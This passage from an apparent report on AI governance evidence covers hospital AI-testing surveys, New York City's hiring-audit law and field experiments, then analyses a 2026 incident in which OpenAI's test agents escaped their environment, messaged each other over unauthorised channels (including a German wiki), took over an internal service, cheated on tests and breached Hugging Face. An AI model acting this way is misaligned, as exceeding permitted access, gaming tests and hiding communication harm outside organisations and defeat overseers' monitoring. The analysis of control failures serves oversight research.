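ISACA's trend is more reliable than any single year's figure. Its respondents may be unusual, but unless the mix of respondents changed between surveys, the rise from 15% to 28% to 38% shows that comprehensive policies became more common.

### A stronger survey: American hospitals

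Some of the best survey evidence on ordinary organizations that use AI comes from hospitals. Many hospitals use predictive models to estimate each patient's risk of, for example, developing sepsis or returning soon after discharge. A model that works well in one hospital can fail in another where patients are older, poorer or sicker, so each hospital needs to test it on its own patients.

The American Hospital Association, a trade group, asks hospitals how they use, evaluate and govern predictive AI in a federally funded annual survey. It invites the chief executive of every US hospital, and the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer, answers. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of acute-care hospitals outside the federal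 system responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. It weights the answers to make the sample resemble all such hospitals in size, ownership, region and other features.

The question was also more precise than the ones about policies. The association asked hospitals what share of their models had been evaluated for accuracy and for bias using data from the hospital or its parent system. It gave differences in false alarms between patients of different races as an example of bias. The results below cover only hospitals that used predictive models.

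| Test on local data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models tested for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models tested for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models tested for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models tested for bias | 73% | 74% |

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published an earlier analysis of the 2023 answers in the journal *Health Affairs*. The university's summary, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), reports that about 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are lower than the 80% and 73% in the table, almost certainly because they leave out hospitals that tested only some of their models. A later paper by Everson, Nong and Richwine, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic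 Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), uses the same rule, counting a hospital as testing only if it evaluated most or all of its models.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about testing their models for accuracy, and 21% did when asked about bias. That leaves only about 3% and 5% that said none of their models had been tested. The survey goes to the person who should know most about the hospital's technology, so "don't know" probably often means that nobody keeps a central record of the tests.

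The survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds of hospitals named a committee or task force, and 60% named department heads. A quarter named four different people or groups. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where managers, risk specialists and internal auditors all check the same model. Having several evaluators could also mean that each assumes another will object. The association did not ask who could stop a hospital from using a model.

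Nobody inspected the tests that hospitals reported, and about half of the hospitals did not respond. Weighting corrects for differences in size or region, but not for the possibility that hospitals with good testing were more likely to respond. If hospitals that did not respond in 2024 were half as likely to have tested most of their models for accuracy as those that did, the true rate would be about 54%, not 71%.

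Even so, thorough testing for bias rose sharply in a year, from 44% to 57%. The share of hospitals doing any testing for bias barely changed, so most of the growth came from hospitals that were already doing some.

Hospitals have since taken up generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) covers 2,203 hospitals from the newest survey, the 2025 one, which had a response rate of 55%. It found that 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. The paper gives no testing rates, and the older survey questions would not fit this software well, because a hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but someone has to read a drafted note closely to find an invented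 symptom.

Hospitals are also building more formal structures for governing AI. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a survey of 233 health systems in which nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some kind of AI governance in 2025, up from 40% in 2024. "Some kind" is a broad category that would include a committee that has met only once.

### Differences by size, sector and region

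Larger companies are more likely to report almost every AI governance practice. In the AI Company Data Initiative, 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion report having an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth under $2 billion. Just over half of the largest companies report a dedicated body to oversee AI, compared with 30% of the smallest. Large companies have more lawyers and specialists, but they also publish longer reports, so the language model has more text to search.

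Gradient Flow's survey includes organisations smaller than a listed company worth $1.5 billion. Of those with 500 or fewer employees, 55% had an AI policy. Medium-sized organisations, with 501 to 5,000 employees, were more likely than large ones to have a policy (81% against 77%) and to have a plan for AI incidents (62% against 51%). Each group had so few respondents that the medium-sized organisations' lead over large ones could easily be due to chance.

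Belonging to a multi-hospital system matters more than size in whether hospitals test their models. In 2024, 74% of large hospitals and 65% of small ones tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in a system and 41% of independent ones. A system can test a model once and share the result, while an independent hospital needs its own statistician. One decision at a large chain's headquarters can also change the survey answers of dozens of hospitals, so the answers are not fully independent of each other.

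A hospital's software supplier may also affect whether it tests its models. Among hospitals using the leading brand of electronic health records, 80% tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. The leading supplier may provide better testing tools, or its customers may be richer.

Companies in sectors close to the technology are more likely to say they follow a formal AI framework. About 34% of communications companies, 27% of IT companies and 24% of financial companies say so, compared with 10% of industrial companies and 3% of energy companies. Energy companies talk about AI less in general, and only a quarter of them have published an AI strategy.

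Regional differences are harder to interpret. In the initiative's data, 23% of British companies and 19% of those elsewhere in Europe report policies to protect workers from harm by AI, compared with 7% to 9% in Latin America, Africa and Asia. European companies are also more likely to let people have their data deleted and withdrawn from AI systems, which EU privacy law encourages. But company size may account for some of these differences, because half of the smallest companies in the sample are in Asia and 45% of the largest are in North America.

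ISACA's polls show little sign that European organizations are ahead. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *AI use outpaces policy & governance in organizations* reports that 31% of European respondents had a formal, comprehensive policy in 2025, against 28% worldwide. Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* reports that 59% of European respondents in 2026 did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, against 56% worldwide. Europe's stricter laws may so far have affected what companies publish more than how prepared they are for an emergency.

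### Do companies with policies have fewer incidents?

None of these surveys shows that AI policies reduce incidents. The outcomes that researchers have linked to AI policies are mostly commercial. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite research by Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance software. The research found that organisations with a visible AI strategy were twice as likely to see AI increase their revenue, but successful companies may be able to afford both a strategy and good software. Gallup associates guidelines on responsible use with greater adoption of AI, which could lead to more incidents.

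A survey that did include questions about incidents could easily make safety policies look harmful, because companies that check for mistakes find more of them. Suppose two retailers' hiring software makes the same ten serious mistakes in a year. One retailer reviews rejected applications every month and finds eight of the mistakes. The other has no review and learns of one, when an applicant complains. The retailer with the monthly review would report eight times as many incidents.

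Researchers would do better to count harms that come to light whether or not the company looks for them, such as court claims or injuries to patients, and to compare the same companies before and after they adopt a policy. They would still have to account for other changes, such as a new manager who wrote the policy and also replaced the worst software.

The hospital survey could provide some of the missing evidence sooner. It already covers how many models a hospital has tested. Adding a question about how many of those models the hospital then corrected or switched off would show how often testing leads to a decision.

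## What field audits and randomised experiments show

The surveys of hospitals and other companies rely on what those organisations report about themselves. In New York City, outsiders have checked whether employers obey an AI law by looking for the documents it requires. Experiments can also measure what a rule does, if researchers change it for randomly chosen firms and compare them with the rest. Few such experiments involve AI, so the best evidence comes from studies of polluting factories and dangerous workplaces.

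### New York City's hiring-software law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

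The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, race and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Employers must have the tool audited to use it, but the audit is not a checkpoint because nobody has to approve the result.

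### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023. They searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

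Leaving out the employers that were not hiring in New York City at the time makes little difference. Of the 267 that were hiring there, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent to applicants by email. Most of the employers were on the list because they hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The list also included employers whose reports the researchers had found in an earlier search, which probably made the 5% too high.

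Employers later published more reports, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits in a city with more than four million jobs.

### Why a missing report does not prove a violation

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

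If a retailer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and work experience 25%, the law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the retailer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, even though the same software still scores the same applicants. The employer decides whether the law covers its use of the software, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

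An employer for which the students found no report may therefore be breaking the law. Or it may not use such software, have decided that its software falls outside the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted a report that the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but not those that had broken the law.

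The true compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. If only 20 did, the 18 reports would mean that 90% had published an audit. If 200 did, the rate would be 9%.

The researchers also asked employers directly, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied an audit report that the students had missed. The remaining employer said that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs because of the law. This is a rare example of an AI rule changing what a company does, although the company avoided the audit rather than fixing its software.

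### Why almost every published result was favourable

The published reports may understate how often hiring software treats groups very differently. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covers and then declined to publish the audit. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the students began their search.

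An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad result. Suppose publishing one would raise the retailer's chance of facing a $5 million discrimination claim from 2% to 10%, increasing its expected cost by $400,000. The maximum penalty for a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The retailer would be better off publishing only if it thought it had at least a 73% chance of being fined that full amount.

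Publishing a good result carries much less risk than publishing a bad one, so the public record may leave out the worst results. Researchers therefore can't use it to find out whether hiring software has become fairer.

### The state's audit of the city

The chance of being fined was far below 73%. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

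The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

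The Comptroller also rechecked the city's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The city had found one problem, but the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how the companies posted the results.

The Comptroller described the 17 problems only as potential violations, and one company can have several, so the number of companies that broke the law, out of the 32, may be lower than 17. But the city had taken the companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had already found their audits, so these companies had made some visible effort to comply. The recheck suggests that even a published audit may not meet the law's requirements, and it provides no evidence about employers that published none.

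Six months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had explained the city's limited enforcement to the City Council. She said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received a significant number of complaints. She said it would continue its "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

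A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. Rejected applicants rarely know whether software ranked them, and they can't compare their scores with other people's. If they did complain, the helpline might send them to the wrong agency. The Comptroller concluded that the city could look for violations without waiting for complaints but rarely did so.

### What the city has done since

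DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their software. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller found.

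The department gave that answer before Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, as commissioner. Its budget and staff have since grown, and it has a new division for research and data analysis, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm lists decisions made by algorithms among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

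The department has become much tougher in other areas. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment the department won, with more than $2.2 million in penalties, against an employment agency that had charged job-seekers illegal fees. None of the cases in that April review involved Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

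Law firms have an interest in warning clients about tougher enforcement, but the extra staff and the cases in other fields make the warning credible. Repeating the 2023 search with the same 391 employers would be an inexpensive way to see whether they have responded, by counting how many more now publish an audit. It still could not show how many are breaking the law.

### How managers respond to news of regulation

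A randomised experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who is exposed to a rule. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than a thousand American managers online. They randomly assigned managers to see information about different actual or proposed AI regulations, then asked what their companies would do.

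The regulations included the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law that would have required companies to assess the effects of their automated systems. They also included California's privacy law and rules from agencies that oversee medicines, road safety and consumer protection. The managers rated the importance of labour, bias, safety, privacy and transparency, and answered questions about adopting AI, hiring and how they would divide their AI budgets.

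The final version, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues' *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2024), found that the information affected managers in three main ways:

- They attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency.
- They intended to adopt less AI.
- They planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethical issues, and less on training their staff to use AI and buying AI software.

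In the 2019 version, industry-specific rules reduced the intention to adopt AI less than general rules did, perhaps because managers find it easier to judge what a rule for their own industry would require.

Random assignment makes it likely that the information caused these differences. But the experiment measured what managers said immediately after reading about regulation, and they may have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. A manager who has just read about a law on bias will also naturally rate bias as important. The managers did not have to spend money or give up a product, and their answers might have been different a month later.

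Even if the managers did what they said, the resulting AI strategy would be at most a written policy, which is level 2 of the five levels of adoption. The lower intention to adopt AI is also hard to interpret, because it may prevent harm if a company drops biased hiring software but cause harm if a hospital delays a useful diagnostic tool. The employer that stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City shows that companies do sometimes react by using less AI, but it is a single case.

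Researchers can test intentions by checking what firms later do. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) did this in a survey of German tax advisers, some of whom received information about how far AI could automate their work. The information raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers then linked the answers to the firms' job advertisements and found that the information had no effect on whether firms advertised a vacancy, which matched the advisers' unchanged hiring plans. Although the experiment was about automation, a study of AI safety rules could use the same method to check whether firms that plan to review their software later hire someone to do it.

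Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of an AI safety rule in real companies. The closest evidence comes from industries where regulators have inspected firms for decades.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, about 20,000 factories operate under pollution rules, and many of the dirtiest must submit an environmental audit every year. Until a two-year experiment began in 2009, the factories always chose and paid their own auditors.

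For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants kept the old system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
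| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average | 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) |
| Who rechecked the readings | Normally nobody | Engineering colleges, which made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of them |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The average fee under the old system was less than the usual cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably making up at least part of their results.

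To see how honestly plants were audited under the old system, the researchers also arranged surprise rechecks at plants that had kept it. They found that 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant's pollution to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked realistic and were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced such false readings by 80%, to about 6% of readings.

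Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly at plants under the new system, where the client could not choose them and somebody might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, when a survey team measured pollution about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

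The new system made the audits more honest, but it did not lead more plants to submit one. About 30% failed to do so in each year, much as before.

Gujarat already had many of the usual safeguards. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. These rules were not enough while plants could look for a lenient auditor and nobody routinely checked the results. Illinois's AI audit law also has rules to keep auditors independent, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Companies hiring auditors under the White House accord also choose and pay them.

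We can't tell which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. An AI law that copied only the random choice of auditor might therefore achieve less than the experiment did.

Checking auditors' work would be easiest where an AI audit produces a number. New York City could recalculate the impact ratios in a fifth of bias audits from the original data, much as the engineering colleges remeasured the pollution. It would be harder to check an auditor's opinion that a frontier developer has adequate safeguards, because two honest experts might disagree, but another team could still repeat some of the tests behind that opinion.

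The penalties may be harder to reproduce for AI audits. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so the owner of a dirty plant could lose a great deal from an honest reading. An honest bias audit under Local Law 144 cannot lead the city to ban the software, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

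### Random inspections in California

Government inspectors can order a company to fix the problems they find, whereas auditors only report them. The effect of these inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit the most dangerous workplaces. A simple comparison with uninspected workplaces could make inspections look harmful, because the inspected ones would have more injuries.

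California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected from lists of employers in dangerous industries. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The estimates were imprecise, and the true fall in injury rates could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 18%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or made companies more likely to close.

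The figures may understate the full effect of an inspection system, because some workplaces that the agency did not visit may also have improved their safety, knowing that they could be inspected. Johnson found signs of this wider effect in a later study of federal workplace inspectors, who issued press releases about employers with large fines. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer safety rules. Johnson estimated that it would have taken about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

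These studies support inspections for AI systems that often cause small harms. An inspector of hiring software could look for unexplained rejections, missing tests or applicants who never received a notice, and researchers could later count how many of these problems remained. New York City could run this experiment by listing employers that probably use such software and inspecting a random half of them. The department would have to look for violations without waiting for complaints, but it declined to do so in its reply to the Comptroller.

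The evidence is weaker for catastrophic risks because catastrophes are too rare for researchers to tell whether inspections make them less likely. Researchers could measure only earlier steps, such as whether a developer completed its required tests or fixed the faults inspectors found.

### A voluntary programme without penalties

A programme in the chemical industry more closely resembles the voluntary promises of AI developers. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade association for chemical companies made its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme with codes of practice on pollution, accidents and worker safety. In its early years, the association did not require outside inspections or set explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

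In a 2000 paper, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared companies in the programme with those outside it. They used government data on the toxic chemicals that about 3,600 plants released between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size and industry.

The members reduced their pollution more slowly than the non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that industries struggle to regulate themselves without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the hard work to others. Economists and sociologists both predict this kind of paper compliance.

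The study did not randomly assign companies to the programme, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that the data did not capture. For example, they may have had older plants that were harder to clean up, or may have joined because they expected trouble. The result is therefore better evidence that membership did not guarantee improvement than that the programme made companies worse.

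Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in two later studies. They found that the programme raised members' pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. Their method depends on assumptions about why companies joined, so the exact numbers are less reliable than those from Gujarat or California.

If both results are right, a likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. A voluntary AI programme might similarly do more to prevent failures that damage the developer than harms to outsiders. The fall in accidents also suggests that a programme without formal penalties can change what companies do when the change serves their own interests.

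King and Lenox could make their comparison because American law had required factories to report their toxic releases since the 1980s, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI has no comparable public record. California's annual summary of AI incidents will not name companies, so researchers cannot use it to compare developers that signed a voluntary agreement with those that did not.

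## OpenAI's internal warnings and checkpoints before and after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI is an unusually well-documented case of how one company handles warnings, which experiments on hundreds of factories can't show, though they can show whether inspections work on average. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the environment where staff were testing the models' hacking abilities and broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI had several chances to act before that, and its own report, emails seen by journalists and employees' accounts show what happened to each warning.

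### What OpenAI's policies required

OpenAI had published two policies on severe risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether the safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with frontier AI laws such as SB 53. The framework's risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Under its incident response plan, employees or automated monitors can report a possible safety incident, and staff then judge how serious it is and notify the right teams. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. The framework's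 description of the safety plan does not specify who may stop a test or what would require someone to stop one.

### Four warnings before the attack

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw these messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss the matter.

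The executives knew of the concern and had the power to act on it. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article. Their role doesn't show that either received or answered the emails. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The incident plan may not have applied, because the employees were pointing out a weak safeguard before anything had gone wrong.

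In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report of 26 August, but did not name the team or say whether the team could stop the work or told anyone who could. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists evading a developer's controls as a form of loss of control, so the team had good reason to report what it saw under the incident plan.

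On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the message channel. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, describes this as the on-call staff's decision, but "advised" could mean that somebody more senior decided.

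The incident plan called for staff to judge how serious the event was and notify the right teams. OpenAI has not published a record of that judgement, so we can't tell whether the on-call staff skipped the step or misjudged the event. The alert may have seemed harmless once they traced it to a hacking test, because such a test is supposed to look like hacking.

On 5 July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and responders investigating another alert found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders shut the service down, repaired the weaknesses they had found and warned the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

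The leaders of the July response had the authority to interrupt the tests, but they lacked information that other staff had. OpenAI says they did not know about the message channel or its significance, although the on-call staff had found the channel eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May.

In OpenAI's July response, an internal review interrupted the tests and led to repairs, but the responders treated the agents' behaviour as a fault in one piece of software. An auditor looking only at that response might have counted the interruption and repairs as level 5 of the five levels of adoption. A company can therefore have a record of stopping tests and still restart them too early.

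### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their agents. By 20 July they had connected the agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and begun shutting down the tests. This was 23 days after the on-call staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

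By this stage response teams were reporting regularly to executives. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Six days later they found another version and shut that down too, so OpenAI apparently had no complete list of what was running, even with the whole company's attention on the problem.

OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of realizing it was involved, although SB 53 probably did not require it to report the incident. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, however, so OpenAI could not easily have kept quiet. OpenAI took weeks to disclose a related case, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

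### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI blames the Hugging Face incident on the models' behaviour, gaps in its safeguards and its weak response to early signs. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI writes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

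The two employees had complained about this gap in safeguards. OpenAI uses software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. Before July, the software covered many training runs and most of the coding work that models did for staff, but not these tests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) had already cited an anonymous staff member who said that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default. OpenAI's later admission of the gap makes both anonymous accounts more credible.

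OpenAI had deliberately switched off some other safeguards because it wanted to measure the most a model could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, since the filter would lower the score, but not to leave out a monitor that only watches.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the company had the benefit of hindsight when it improved the monitors in its investigation. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the June alert, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

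The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated how the models behaved, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes mainly from the company.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most expensive change was to pause some of its training. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

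The company also delayed Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, confirmed the Critical rating and announced that the company's safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI has since published safety results for the model under the name GPT-6 Astra.

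The Astra delay is good evidence of level 5, because a threshold OpenAI had written down in advance led it to hold back a valuable product. However, OpenAI itself measured the model's ability, chose the safeguards and judged them adequate.

It is harder to say how much of this the Hugging Face attack caused. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but wrote a week later that it was strengthening them in response to both the attack and Astra's abilities. The Critical rating would have required stronger safeguards for Astra even without the attack.

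The table separates what OpenAI says it has done from what it had only promised in August.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Stop training and running the research model behind most of the attack | Done on 25 July |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Done |
| Delay Astra and strengthen its safeguards | Done |
| Monitor all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack | Required since August |
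| Pause activity after the most severe alerts unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | In use, as an expectation of staff |
| Stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| Define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate | Promised |
| Specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it | Promised |
| Revise the *Preparedness Framework* | Promised |

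Outsiders can confirm few of the completed changes, although the White House official corroborates the delay to Astra. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A test that used $1 million of computing power would therefore cost about another $200,000 to monitor, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

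Under the 30-minute rule, on-call staff are expected to stop a test unless they can show that the alert is a false positive. In June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule might still have failed then, because staff could have called the alert a false positive once they had traced it to one of OpenAI's own tests. To prevent this, OpenAI needs to define which behaviour staff must treat as serious even in a test. It had promised those definitions but not yet provided them.

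### The dismissal of three safety employees

A better procedure also works only if employees are willing to use it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. It did not link the dismissals to the investigation or to METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In a joint letter reported by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the three wrote that the dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak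 up.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so neither outsiders nor other employees can judge who is right. The dismissals could therefore discourage warnings even if OpenAI had good grounds. SB 53's protections for safety staff do not extend to reports made to an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI has since agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, under restrictions that some researchers criticise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

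### Similar incidents at other developers

Other developers also lost control of models during internal work. Anthropic had disclosed in April that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. Booth reports that a researcher found out from an email the model sent while the researcher was having lunch in a park. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

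Meta said an outside testing company had set up its test incorrectly, which let the model reach the internet, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). A contractor's mistake differs from staff dismissing an alert. The disclosures therefore show that internal tests at several companies can endanger outsiders, but not that Anthropic or Meta ignored warnings.

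Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic postponed training its next model.

We can't use these cases to calculate how often companies mishandle warnings. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but to calculate a rate we would also need the number of tests and alerts. If OpenAI's on-call staff received 300 similar alerts in June and 299 came from harmless tests, letting the June test continue would have been a normal decision that went badly wrong. If they received only three, it would look much more careless.

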